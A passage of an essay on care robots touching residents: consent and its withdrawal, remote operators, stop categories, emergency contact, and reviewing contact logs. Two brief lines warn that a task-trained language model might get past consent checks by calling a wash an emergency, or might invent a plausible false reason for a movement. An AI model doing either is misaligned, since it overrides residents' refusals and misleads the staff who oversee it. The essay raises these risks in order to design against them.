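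In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose similar boundaries for fleets of robots. A robot may ask another to do something but can't relax the other's rules. If robot A may make requests of B, and B of C, A doesn't by default have authority over C. Software researchers have comparable rules. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) requires an agent that delegates part of a task to pass on only the permissions that part needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can prevent a permission from growing as agents pass it along, and *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes limits on how many times agents may pass it on.

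Cancelling a permission is harder than limiting it. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), when a user withdraws consent partway through a task, another agent may continue as if the consent were still in force. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) reports that current systems for passing work between agents have no built-in way to pass consent from one agent to the next.

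Some designs would be dangerous if a care robot copied them unchanged. In Qin and colleagues' design, a cancellation takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. If the whole arm wash is one action, the second robot could continue for up to four minutes after the resident withdrew her consent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system in which an agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation is still valid. That rule is sensible for a shared database, but with touch, a single refusal has to cancel the permission, even if the authorisations from the care plan, the named carer and another robot's record are all still valid.

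Very short permissions can limit the harm from lost messages. If one robot holds a resident's leg while another washes it, each could have a permission that lasts 0.2 seconds and renews only while neither robot has detected a refusal. If the connection fails, both permissions run out. A cloth moving at 10 cm per second would travel 2 cm in those 0.2 seconds. The robot holding the leg would then have to lower it gently rather than let go.

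The law gives little help with any of this. Haklidir examined the EU's AI Act, data-protection regulation, Machinery Regulation and revised product liability directive, and concluded that none treats passing consent between robots as a distinct problem.

### When a remote operator takes over

A robot that gets stuck while washing a resident may hand control to a person elsewhere, who watches through its cameras and moves its arms. The resident may notice little difference, but a stranger is now washing her, and her permission for a machine to wash her doesn't cover that.

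A remote operator should therefore never take over automatically during contact. If the robot can't continue alone, it should take its hands off her if that is safe, cover her, and keep the operator's video off while it explains: "I can't finish this by myself. I can ask Priya, who works for the robot company, to control my arms. She'd see you through my camera. Or Denise can finish." If she agrees to Priya, the software opens a new record naming Priya. A change of shift requires another record.

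An operator may watch a resident without moving the robot's arms, so the record should list viewing and control as separate actions. A resident might let the operator steer the robot's wheels out of a tangled blanket while she is covered, but not let the operator watch her being washed.

Who prepared the movement matters less. Madan and colleagues, for example, produced PrioriTouch's hand paths by remote control. If a robot replays a path that an engineer recorded last month on a mannequin, the engineer is not watching or touching the resident, so the resident does not need to be introduced to the engineer.

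The home also has to know who the operator is. It should require the same background checks and training as it does for carers who give intimate care. Each operator should sign in personally, because no individual could be held accountable if the company shared one password. An operator who covers several homes could connect to the wrong room, so the resident's identity has to be checked both at the operator's end and in the room.

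The operator's commands should pass through the same software as the robot's own. If Priya steers the cloth towards an area outside the record, the arm should stop at the boundary, as a surgeon's instrument does. She may have a good reason to go further, such as a sore that needs cleaning. She can ask the resident or call Denise, but she should have no button that removes the boundary.

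## Stopping, calling a human and acting in an emergency

Contact can go wrong even when a software boundary stops the robot's arm from leaving the permitted area. The resident may change her mind while the cloth is on her forearm, or the robot may lose track of her shoulder under the blanket. In either case the robot must interrupt the contact, and the safest way to do that depends on whether it is holding her up.

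### Events that interrupt a contact

The working scheme has six such events. In the table, "pause" means the robot keeps still with its hands in place, and "withdraw" means it takes its hands off her and moves its arms clear. The responses apply only when the robot is not supporting her weight.

| Event | Routine | Body-care | Intimate | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses | Withdraw | Withdraw and tell a carer | Withdraw, cover her, call the named carer | Withdraw |
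| She seems to be in pain | Withdraw and ask | Withdraw and ask; call a carer if it happens again | Withdraw, cover her, call the named carer | Withdraw |
| The plan drifts into a stricter class or a new area | Pause and ask | Pause; replan, or meet the stricter requirements | Withdraw and ask | Withdraw |
| Tracking of her body becomes uncertain | Pause | Pause; withdraw after two seconds | Withdraw and cover her | Withdraw |
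| Force exceeds its limit | Withdraw and ask | Withdraw; a carer checks her | Withdraw, cover her; a carer checks her | Withdraw; a carer checks her |
| The link to the permission software fails | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw and cover her | Withdraw |

Drift is the least obvious of these events, because the robot may be moving exactly as planned. If the resident slides down the bed during a leg wash, a stroke planned to end on her thigh may end at her groin.

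The robot may also lose its link to the staff call system while the permission software still works. It can then continue an arm wash but not an intimate wash, which requires the named carer to be within call.

Emergency contact has no column because it follows a different rule. If the robot has caught the resident and the force on her ribs is too high, it should change its grip or lower her, since withdrawing would drop her. Contact that the resident has refused has no column either, because the robot should not make it.

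Most alarms in a system like this will be false, since real trouble is rare. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company's draft proposal for supervising robots after certification, recommends pairing unreliable alarms with responses that cause little disruption. The robot should therefore pause first, as it should when signs of refusal are doubtful, and call a carer only after a clear sign of trouble or a failed pause.

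Several people may be able to stop the robot, and they won't all react at the same moment. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a dancer lay on cushions, with their prostheses off, while a robot arm moved nearby. The dancer drew in their arms and glanced at the person holding the stop button. About seven seconds later, the robot arm swung towards the dancer's legs and the power went off. One participant remarked that each person involved would have a different stopping point. The resident, the carer and any remote operator should each be able to stop the robot without the others agreeing.

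### Why stopping is not letting go

*ARC-2* distinguishes between withdrawing a robot's authority and stopping its motors, two things engineers easily confuse. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot loses its authorisation while moving a patient from bed to wheelchair. Stopping the motors at that moment may cause the harm that the safeguard was meant to prevent.

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop a machine. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, summarises them. The table's last two columns apply them to the resident.

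| Stop category | What happens | During an arm wash | During a lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | The arm may sag onto her or lock in place | The robot may drop her or trap her in locked arms |
| 1 | The robot stops under control, then power goes off | Safe if the arm has moved clear first | Brakes may hold her, but the motors can't lower her |
| 2 | The robot stops under control and keeps its power | The arm can then withdraw | The robot can hold her, then lower her |

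A lift therefore needs a category 2 stop wherever possible. Eide and Holt's protocol, however, allows an immediate category 0 stop after a collision or a breach of the force limit, whatever the robot is doing. If the robot were holding a person, that stop would be dangerous unless brakes kept its arms in place and a carer could release the brakes.

The robot may also need power to keep itself upright. *Physical AI* notes that a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride may fall. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the safe state after a stop is a balanced stand, and the robot stands still if it loses its connection. According to Miller and colleagues, AIREC, the humanoid that carried a mannequin to a wheelchair, has a strict stability monitor that halts the motion if the robot's balance point leaves the area its base supports. A frightened resident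 who twisted in the robot's arms might trigger such a halt when she was hardest to hold.

A carer must also be able to move a stopped arm. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot with two kinds of emergency stop. With the first, the motors hold their position, and the crew can press a button to move the arm by hand. The second cuts the power, and mechanical brakes lock the joints. If a care robot had only the second kind, a resident could be stuck in its grip with nobody in the room who knew how to release them.

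The opposite approach, letting the arms go soft, suits someone who is already sitting down. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses the design of MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports women with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. The patient or the radiographer can say "stop", which blocks movement but keeps the sensors on. When the session ends, the arms become compliant for a few seconds until staff take over. The patient stays in her wheelchair, which carries most of her weight, whereas a resident being lifted would fall if the robot's arms went soft.

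### When she says "stop" in mid-air

Suppose a robot takes 40 seconds to move a resident from her bed to a wheelchair, and she says "stop" after 15. The robot can hold her where she is, return her to the bed or complete the move.

| Choice | Time she stays in the air | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold her until a carer comes | Three minutes, if that is how long the carer takes | She goes nowhere she hasn't chosen | Longest unwanted contact; the hold may hurt or fail |
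| Return her to the bed | 15 seconds | Undoes the move she objected to | The robot needs a tested way back and a clear bed |
| Complete the move | 25 seconds | Follows the planned motion | Puts her where she may have refused to go |

Holding her prolongs the contact she objected to, even though it looks like the most obedient option because the robot stops. It makes sense only for a second or two, while the robot says, "I've stopped. You're still off the bed. Bed or chair?" The question doesn't reopen her refusal, since she has to come down somewhere. If she doesn't answer, the robot should take her to the nearer of the two, which is the bed at 15 seconds and the chair at 35. Being put down in the chair would not mean that she had agreed to stay in it, so a carer would have to offer to move her back.

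AIREC's demonstration replayed a fixed motion from bed to chair, and a robot that works this way has no recorded motion for returning her to the bed. Running the recording in reverse might not work, because she may have slipped a few centimetres and no longer be resting on the arms as she did on the way up. Developers would have to train the robot to lower her from many points along the route, and test it from each. The bed must also stay free until she is settled in the chair, so the carer shouldn't start stripping it before then.

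All three choices continue the contact after she has refused it, which the scheme otherwise forbids. The scheme therefore needs a narrow exception for the support that gets her down safely. She should know about this exception before the lift. The robot might say, "This takes forty seconds. Once you're off the bed I can't just let go. If you say stop, I'll put you down on the bed or the chair, whichever is closer. Shall I lift you?" She could ask for a different rule, such as always returning to the bed. She is agreeing to a way down, so the robot can't treat her yes as a promise to finish the transfer.

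The robot should then raise her two centimetres, pause and ask how the hold feels. Some people will discover only then that they hate it, and the robot can lower them from that height in a second.

Staff also need to agree beforehand who will come and how she will signal if she can't speak. Until the procedure for getting her down has worked repeatedly with this robot, a carer should stand beside her. Eide and Holt give another reason for having a carer there. In their hypothetical example, trained raters judge how well a robot preserves dignity in wheelchair transfers, but they don't agree closely enough for the scores to support certification, so a human has to supervise that aspect of every transfer. Real raters would probably also find it hard to agree on a score for dignity.

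Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from bad timing and misunderstanding rather than broken parts. One was a patient moving before the robot had returned to a safe resting position. Similarly, the resident might hear "I've stopped" and try to climb down, so the robot has to tell her that she is still in the air. MammoBot's revised requirements include a settling period after each change of posture and fresh checks after an interruption. A care robot should make the same checks before it touches her again, because she may have moved.

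Once she is safely back on the bed, the robot should need new permission to restart the lift. In the factory study of humanoids, the robot cannot move after any stop until a human acknowledges the stop. That rule would be excessive if the robot stopped because she said "that's cold", when her own yes is enough. After a fault or a breach of the force limit, the robot should need both a carer's reset and her yes.

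### A separate layer that checks each action

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who also proposed permission boundaries for fleets of robots, have designed software that could apply these rules. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* separates the program that plans a robot's work, which can only propose actions, from a "runtime governance layer" that decides whether each action may go ahead. For example, the planner could propose washing the resident's groin, but the robot could do so only if the layer allowed it.

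1. An admission check looks up the skill "wash" and the permissions it needs, and accepts, rejects, defers or escalates the request.
2. A policy check examines the details, such as the body area and the force, and allows, modifies, denies or escalates the action.
3. If the action starts, a monitor compares what is happening with the rules.
4. If something goes wrong, the layer can pause or stop the action, return to an earlier safe state, or hand over to a human.
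5. The layer logs each decision.

In care work, the layer's option to modify an action needs a limit. The layer may slow the cloth or reduce its pressure, but it may not move the wash to another part of her body, because she agreed only to the part that the robot described.

Qin and colleagues prove that no request can skip the two checks. They assume that the motors accept commands only from the layer, so the proof would not hold if a maintenance port or a remote operator's connection could send commands directly to the motors.

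The layer gives humans authority in five modes, which fit the contact classes reasonably well.

| Mode | What the human does | Where the scheme would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | Approves the action before it starts | Intimate contact; body-care for someone who lacks capacity |
| Approval on escalation | Decides only when the layer flags a high risk | Body-care that the care plan already covers |
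| Interrupt enabled | Pauses or stops the action at any time | Every class |
| Takeover enabled | Takes direct control | A stuck lift; a task she won't accept from the robot |
| Review only | Inspects the action afterwards | Routine and emergency contact, alongside the power to interrupt |

The modes describe supervisors and make no separate provision for the person the robot touches. A carer's approval would satisfy the first mode even if the resident had said no, so the software has to check her consent separately. It also has to do this when a carer at the bedside or a remote operator takes over.

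### What the simulations measured

Qin and colleagues tested the layer on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. They ran each method through 1,000 trials, in which the software attempted forbidden actions or, during permitted ones, ran into trouble such as excessive force or a person coming too close. In a separate test, it had to recover from failures such as a dropped grasp.

| Method | Forbidden actions blocked | Violations detected during an action | Unsafe actions that continued | Successful recoveries |
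|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Checks before the start only | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The third row matters most for touch. Software that checked each action only at the start blocked as many forbidden actions as the full layer but detected nothing afterwards. After confirming the resident's consent at 8:02, a robot built that way would miss her refusal at 8:04.

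The size of the improvement largely reflects the team's own assumptions. They set the monitor's chance of noticing a violation at between 30 and 90 per cent, depending on the simulated setting, with an average of 60 per cent, close to the observed 61.3 per cent. They acknowledge the possible circularity and reran the trials at different sensitivities. At the highest setting no unsafe action continued, but the results don't include false alarms, which are the main drawback of a sensitive monitor. If false alarms stopped a resident's wash every few seconds, the resident would soon want the sensitivity turned down.

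The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close. It checked for these cases only in the setting meant for shared spaces, so its detection rate in that setting was presumably much higher, though the team doesn't report it separately. A home would need to make sure nobody left its robot in another setting.

The return to an earlier safe state worked in 53.3 per cent of cases, partly because some skills could not be undone. Even when a skill could be undone, the return succeeded in only 88 to 92 per cent of attempts. Putting the resident back on the bed is a return of this kind, and a failure rate of one in ten would rule out the lift.

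The layer blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval when the human approval step was on, and let them all through when it was off. The approvals were random signals, so the test doesn't show whether a busy carer would decide well. None of the trials included a refusal or a person in pain, and the team has not yet tested the layer on a physical robot.

Speed, at least, does not seem to be an obstacle. In simulation, the two checks together took no more than 0.72 millionths of a second in 99 per cent of cases. Qin and colleagues expect messages on a real robot to add 100 to 500 millionths of a second per call, still far too little for a resident to notice.

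### Where such layers fail

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on authorising robot actions as they happen. It reports no new experiments, and Or runs a company, STATE16, but the weaknesses the review describes apply directly to care.

A silent failure occurs when the robot acts on wrong information without detecting the error. Suppose the resident has turned over under the blanket since the robot last estimated her position, 20 seconds ago. The robot plans to touch her thigh, and she has permitted contact there, so every check passes, but the cloth lands on her buttock. The layer therefore has to check the quality of its evidence as well as the plan. For instance, it could refuse to start a contact if the position estimate is more than a fifth of a second old.

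Another weakness is a correct decision that comes too late. Or uses a standard formula for the distance a robot needs to stop:

stopping distance = v × τ + v² / (2a) + margin

Here *v* is the speed, *τ* the delay before braking starts, and *a* the braking deceleration. Suppose the robot needs one second to recognise the word "no", and its arm can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared. Leaving out the margin, a cloth moving at 10 cm per second travels another 11 cm after she speaks, compared with about 2 cm at 2 cm per second. The faster the arm moves, the less her refusal can prevent, so the robot should slow down as it approaches an intimate area, even when the force is tiny.

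Or also warns that a fallback isn't automatically safe, and that stopping, calling a human and switching to a backup controller each need their own conditions. For example, Qin and colleagues' layer halts all actions by default if it crashes, which they admit could itself cause failures when time is critical. By default, a care robot should start no new contact and finish putting down anyone it is holding. A simple controller inside the robot must be able to do this without the layer.

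### While the robot waits for staff

A call for help has no guaranteed reply. Suppose carers take four minutes on average to reach the room, and the waits follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. If the robot can safely hold the resident in the air for two minutes, the chance that someone arrives in time is

1 − e^(−2/4)

or about 39 per cent. A robot that relied on help would fail more often than not, so it must have a way to lower her alone.

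Eide and Holt propose that the authorisation state in advance who is qualified to take over, how long they have to respond, and what the robot does if nobody comes. They have no data on suitable response times and invite practitioners to provide some. For the resident's lift, the entry might read "Denise or Amir takes over at the bedside; if neither does, the robot immediately lowers the resident onto the bed or the chair, whichever is nearer".

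*Physical AI* notes that a robot needs a safe waiting behaviour whenever a delay could outlast its safety margin. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) says that when a handover to a human fails, the robot should stay in a safe state and alert the operator. In a care home, much of this behaviour consists of looking after the resident. If the robot has stopped halfway through an intimate wash, it should cover the resident with a dry blanket, keep its arms away from her, and put a towel where her good hand can reach it. It should tell her whom it has called and, if it knows, how long they will be. If the named carer doesn't answer within a minute, it should call someone else.

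The robot must not treat a carer's silence as approval. Nor should it use the wait to ask the resident again.

Frequent calls make replies slower for everyone. *Physical AI* reports a study in which ten people supervised simulated robots while playing a memory-card game. ThriftyDAgger, a method for choosing when to ask for help, reduced the burden of interruptions and improved performance on both tasks. The robots were putting pegs into holes, though, so the study didn't test how delays affect a person receiving care, who may get cold or embarrassed while waiting.

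### Conditions for emergency contact

The scheme lets the robot touch someone without asking only if all five of these conditions hold.

1. Serious physical harm is imminent, meaning that it will probably happen within seconds unless the robot acts.
2. There is no time to ask her or to get a carer.
3. She has not refused this kind of help, as far as the robot's records and her present behaviour show.
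4. The robot uses the least contact that will prevent the harm, and stops when the danger has passed.
5. The robot calls for help immediately, without waiting to see whether it succeeds.

The first two conditions keep presumed consent within its narrow legal limits. They are deliberately stricter than the rules for staff, who can assess a danger that develops more slowly and decide how to respond.

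**Catching a fall.** The resident's knees give way beside the bed. If her hips are 90 cm from the floor, free fall would take about 0.43 seconds. A real fall lasts somewhat longer, but still not long enough for the robot to ask permission and get an answer. Her instruction not to stroke her hand has nothing to do with falling, so the third condition also holds. The least contact condition is harder to meet.

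Suppose she weighs 50 kg, drops a height *h* before the robot catches her, and comes to rest over a further distance *d*. The average force on her body is

F = m × g × (1 + h/d)

Catching a frail woman after a 20 cm drop and stopping her over 30 cm would take about 820 newtons, more than four times the 180 newtons that the factory table allows for sustained contact at the pelvis. A broad forearm would spread the load but could still break her ribs. Guiding her to the floor is gentler, because a steady upward force of 200 newtons over the whole 90 cm would absorb about 41 per cent of the fall's energy without the robot having to stop her abruptly. The robot should then let go and leave her on the floor until a carer has checked her for injuries.

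Suppose a robot is feeding a resident breakfast when her room-mate shouts, "She's choking!" This is a good reason for the robot to take the spoon away, call a carer and look at her. It doesn't authorise the robot to grab her, because she may only be coughing. If she can cough or speak, air is still getting through, and she first needs encouragement to keep coughing.

If she can't make a sound, the harm is imminent, but she can still answer by nodding. The robot should ask, "Are you choking?" and offer to support her while she leans forward. A first-aider would then strike her between the shoulder blades and, if that failed, thrust upwards into her abdomen. None of the robots described so far has done either to a person, and an untested thrust could injure her badly.

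That leaves the case in which she is suffocating, the nearest carer is four minutes away, and a clumsy attempt by the robot to clear her airway might be better than none. The home should prevent this. Unless someone has shown that the robot can clear an airway, it should feed a person with swallowing problems only when a trained human is close enough to clear the airway.

If a resident collapses and her record contains a refusal of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the robot must not start chest compressions, even if someone has taught it how. It calls a carer, says that a refusal is on record, and leaves the decision to the people who come. In England and Wales, an advance decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. A robot that finds the words "no CPR" in a note can't judge whether the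 refusal meets those requirements.

Someone who has refused resuscitation has not refused help when she is choking or falling, so the record has to list each kind of emergency help separately. Even if no refusal is on record, the robot shouldn't improvise. Hospitals already use machines that compress the chest, but staff decide to use them and put them in place.

A resident might also say, while she has capacity, that she never wants the robot to catch her. Staff should make sure she understands that she could break a hip, and offer to have a person walk with her instead. If she still refuses, the third condition fails and the robot must not catch her. It shouldn't be her walking companion either, since its presence would suggest protection it can't give.

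### Whether a robot that can catch someone must do so

A robot has no duties of its own, so any duty to the people around it falls on the care home and the manufacturer. English law generally doesn't require a passer-by to rescue a stranger, but a care home owes its residents reasonable care. That duty doesn't settle whether every robot in the building has to catch everyone who trips.

The case for a duty to act is strongest when the robot is already walking with the resident. She may lean further or leave her stick behind because the robot is there, which makes it partly responsible for the risk. A home should use a robot to walk with her only if the robot can support her or guide her down, and the home should ask her about this contact before the walk. Since the robot may have to take her weight, the walk counts as body-care from the start and needs her agreement.

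To catch falling people reliably, a robot carrying linen down the corridor would have to watch everyone's gait all day and keep its hands free. It would also have to lunge at frail people, sometimes by mistake. It is more reasonable to require the robot to call for help and keep out of the way, unless tests have shown that its catches prevent more injuries than they cause. A robot that is lifting one resident must not drop her to save another.

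False alarms would be common. Suppose the resident takes 500 walks with the robot and falls on one of them. If the robot recognises 95 per cent of falls and wrongly reports one on 2 per cent of the other walks, it will make about ten needless grabs for every real catch. It should therefore start by stiffening the arm she is already holding, if she has agreed to this, and catch her fully only when it measures her dropping.

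### How a loose definition would be abused

If "emergency" covered any contact that prevents harm, it would include most of the care that residents refuse. A wet pad can cause a sore, and a resident who skips her wash may get a rash. Both are real harms, but they develop over hours, so a carer has time to come.

Holding someone back would be even easier to relabel. A woman with dementia who heads for the front door in the evening might fall on the step, so a robot with a loose rule could hold her arm every time and record it as fall prevention. Holding her arm like this is restraint, and only a human may decide on it. Under the five conditions, the robot could walk beside her and call Amir, but could touch her only if she started to fall.

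A short-staffed home could also let a problem grow until it became urgent. If the robot may not wash a resident who refuses in the morning, but may wash her despite her refusal once her skin is breaking down that afternoon, the home gains from waiting. Washing should therefore stay off the list of emergency actions, however urgent it becomes, because by then the resident needs a nurse.

Developers may also be tempted to overuse the emergency label, because it removes the need for consent and staff approval. A language model trained to complete tasks might learn to get past the checks by describing a wash as urgent, so the model should not be able to declare an emergency. The robot should take emergency action only in response to a short list of measured events, such as a sudden drop of the person's hips, and only with movements that developers have tested for those events. Its emergency permission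 should expire after perhaps 30 seconds and be extended only to hold or lower someone who would otherwise fall.

The compulsory call for help also discourages misuse, because a home that used emergency contact to save staff time would have to send a carer to the room each time.

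## Reviewing contact after it has happened

Checks before and during contact miss some unsafe or unwelcome touches. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, 22 per cent of unsafe actions continued even with every check running. A resident may lie still through a touch she dislikes and mention it only later. The home can still identify these contacts and change what the robot may do the next morning, provided the robot has kept a record that staff can compare with the resident's account.

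### From flight recorders to contact records

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a robot equivalent of the flight recorders that large aircraft have carried since 1958. It would continuously store sensor readings and internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why a robot caused an accident.

The RoboTIPS research project then built and tested recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an ethical black box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues followed with a draft standard for public comment in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), by other researchers, includes the recorder among its recommended designs but warns that it is hard to decide which ethical measures to record. The project's *Publications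 and useful links* page lists a 2025 paper on using recorders to investigate psychological accidents, and unwanted touch fits that category better than it fits the category of collisions.

The draft standard has fields for the controller's commands to each motor and what the motor did, which helps to separate a bad plan from bad execution. It also has fields for touch-sensor readings, the robot's speech, and its decisions with their reasons. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour.

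However, its suggested settings would miss a lot of touch. By default, the recorder stores motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds. A cloth moving at 10 cm per second travels 20 cm in that time, so it could cross the resident's groin between two entries. At 50 entries per second, it would move only 2 mm between them. New entries also overwrite the oldest ones when the memory is full, so the record of Tuesday's wash may be gone by the time the resident tells her daughter about it on Sunday. The standard has no field for consent or body area, although manufacturers can add their own.

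The table shows a fuller record, for a leg wash that goes wrong.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned contact | Cloth on her left thigh, ending 4.7 cm short of the groin; other hand under her knee |
| Actual contact, as the robot estimates it | Left thigh and knee; groin for 0.8 seconds |
| Class | Planned as body-care, became intimate |
| Authorisation relied on | Her yes at 8:31 to "your legs, but not between them"; care-plan entry for leg washing |
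| Words exchanged | The robot's request; "Go on"; later, "Oi, not there" |
| Force | Average 5 newtons, maximum 9 |
| Interruptions | She objected at 8:33:20; the cloth lifted at 8:33:21 |
| Quality of evidence | A blanket hid her left hip, so the robot inferred its position from her knee |
| Robot and people | Robot and software version; Denise on duty; no remote operator |
| Outcome | Robot withdrew, covered her and called Denise |
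| Her account | "It went where I'd said it shouldn't. It didn't hurt." |

The rows on evidence quality and software version follow a minimal record that Or proposes for decisions to authorise a robot's actions. For each action, Or also recommends recording when the robot proposed it, when the software decided on it, and when it became too late to prevent. A reviewer could use these times to separate refusals that stopped the robot before it touched a new area from refusals that the robot acted on too late.

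If staff approval was necessary, the record should name the person who gave it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard under which audit logs should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the decision. A blank authorisation row reveals what Haklidir calls a "consent gap", in which no identifiable consent authorises what the robot did.

### When the log and the resident disagree

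The robot's estimate of where it touched someone comes from the same sensors that may have caused the mistake. If it does not detect that the cloth has reached the groin, it will record a normal thigh wash. Only the resident, or a carer who was watching, can correct that entry.

A staged accident shows how much one missing sensor can affect an investigation. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out a dispute in a warehouse. Paul, wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms, argued with his co-worker Mike, and Mike fell. Later, a box Paul was lifting fell on his face. Two volunteer investigators who had seen none of this interviewed the people involved and examined the exoskeleton's recorder, which took 12 readings once a second.

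The second accident was easy to explain, because every reading dropped to zero when the exoskeleton lost power. But the investigators couldn't establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The recorder showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the log. We can't tell from one case how often recorders settle such disputes. But most disputes about care will resemble the scuffle more than the power failure, because they will be about what happened between two bodies.

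Staff should ask the resident what happened before they look at the log, and write down her answer even if it conflicts with the log. If they read the log first, they may talk her out of an accurate memory.

The person may also ask the robot why it touched her there. The draft standard suggests that a recorder could help the robot answer, but acknowledges that letting the controller read the recorder would break the one-way rule. Reading a copy of the record instead would avoid this. The robot should then give only the recorded reason, because a language model could easily produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the movement.

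### How closely to review each class

| Class | What staff review | When | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | A random sample for each resident | Monthly | A senior carer |
| Body-care | A random sample, and a conversation with her | Weekly for the first month, then monthly | A carer who did not write the care-plan entry |
| Comfort | A conversation with her, and any comfort contact shortly before a request | Monthly | A carer she gets on with |
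| Intimate | Every record, and a brief question to her | The same day, with a longer conversation each month | The named carer; someone else for the conversation |
| Emergency | Every contact, including false alarms | Before the shift ends | A nurse and the manager |
| Against refusal | Every contact | The same day, before the robot touches her again | The manager and someone from outside the home |

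The last row should rarely be needed, but it includes the seconds in which a robot lowers someone who said "stop" while being held in the air. Even if that contact was justified, a reviewer should check that the robot took the shortest way down.

The conversations need specific questions. "Are you happy with the robot?" invites a polite yes, whereas "Was there anywhere you'd rather it hadn't touched?" gives the resident something specific to answer. A drawing of a body helps if she has trouble finding words. She may not want to discuss her washes every month, and she can decline without losing the right to complain later.

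An advocate can support the resident in speaking or speak on her behalf. In England, the Care Act 2014 requires the local authority to arrange an independent advocate for a safeguarding enquiry if the person would have substantial difficulty taking part and has nobody suitable to help. That duty doesn't cover ordinary reviews of robot contact, so the home would have to invite the resident's daughter or a local advocacy service, with the resident's agreement if she has capacity. If she can't describe what happened, the advocate can ask carers whether she has started to flinch at the sound of the robot's motors. The advocate should also be able to choose some of the contacts for review, because a home that chooses them all can avoid the awkward ones.

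### What a random sample can find

If a fault affects 1 contact in 200, the chance that a random sample of *n* contacts includes at least one fault is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

If 1 contact in 200 is faulty, a reviewer who checks 100 contacts has a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. Checking 600 raises the chance to 95 per cent but takes ten hours at a minute each. As with the tests of body tracking, finding no faults in 300 contacts is still consistent with a true fault rate of about 1 per cent. In a home with 12,000 robot contacts a month, that rate would mean 120 faults a month.

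These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. A reviewer who misses three in ten has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one fault in a sample of 600, and nobody can find a fault from a log that records the cloth's position incorrectly. A carer should therefore watch the contact as it happens for part of the routine sample. Walking down the corridor beside the robot takes a few minutes and needs no recording.

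Staff can add contacts that look suspicious to the review, such as those with long pauses or poor tracking. These should not replace the random sample, because the robot's warnings don't cover mistakes it failed to detect.

### How an average hides one person's harm

Suppose the home has 40 residents and the robot touches each of them 300 times a month. Sixty faults among those 12,000 contacts make a rate of 0.5 per cent, whether each resident had one or two faults or one woman had all 60, which is two a day. One resident could have all the faults if, for example, her weak leg lies at an angle that the robot's model of the body doesn't fit.

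A random sample of 600 would include about 15 of her contacts, of which about three would be faulty. A reviewer who reported only three faults in 600 would miss that a fifth of her contacts are faulty. The home should instead sample 15 contacts from each resident and report each resident's results separately. The chance of finding at least one faulty contact among her 15 is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96 per cent.

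The method is much less likely to catch rarer faults. If 5 per cent of her contacts were faulty, a sample of 15 would have only a 54 per cent chance of including a faulty one. She would have had 15 bad contacts that month, and asking her would probably reveal the problem sooner.

### From a finding to a changed permission

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues propose a method called why-because analysis. Investigators list the events that led to an accident, including things that should have happened but didn't, and link each to its causes. To test a link, they ask whether the later event would still have occurred without the earlier one. In the leg wash, the cloth probably wouldn't have reached the resident's groin if the blanket hadn't hidden her hip. The robot should also have paused when it lost sight of the hip, but it inferred the position from her knee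 and carried on. Telling staff to fold blankets more carefully wouldn't correct the robot's failure to pause.

The cause of an incident can lie outside the care interaction itself. Winfield and colleagues work through a fictional case in which a home robot fails to notice that an elderly woman has fallen, and investigators conclude that a cleaner's regular use of disinfectant wipes almost certainly damaged its sensors. A robot that washes people could face the same risk, because it would need disinfecting after every resident.

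Aviation investigators keep this kind of inquiry separate from blame so that people will speak openly. A care home can only partly do the same. It can promise Denise that admitting she left the blanket in the way won't lead to discipline, but it can't promise to keep possible abuse from the authorities. The home should explain this limit to staff before they speak.

Staff should narrow permissions quickly in response to findings. On the morning of the leg wash, Denise can stop the robot from washing this resident above the knee without waiting for proof. If the same software runs on every robot in the building, the manager should suspend thigh washing for all 40 residents that day. Restoring the permission takes longer because engineers must correct the fault, staff must test the correction, a professional must approve the task again, and the resident must agree to it. If she no longer wants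 the robot, the permission is not restored. A long run of records without faults is never enough by itself to widen a permission.

This caution disadvantages a resident who would rather be washed by the robot than by a human carer. Each suspension should therefore have a review date, perhaps a week ahead, and she should be able to ask for an earlier one. If she lacks the capacity to agree to a wider permission, her earlier refusals stand, and a carer still decides about each body-care or intimate contact.

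### Evidence without pictures

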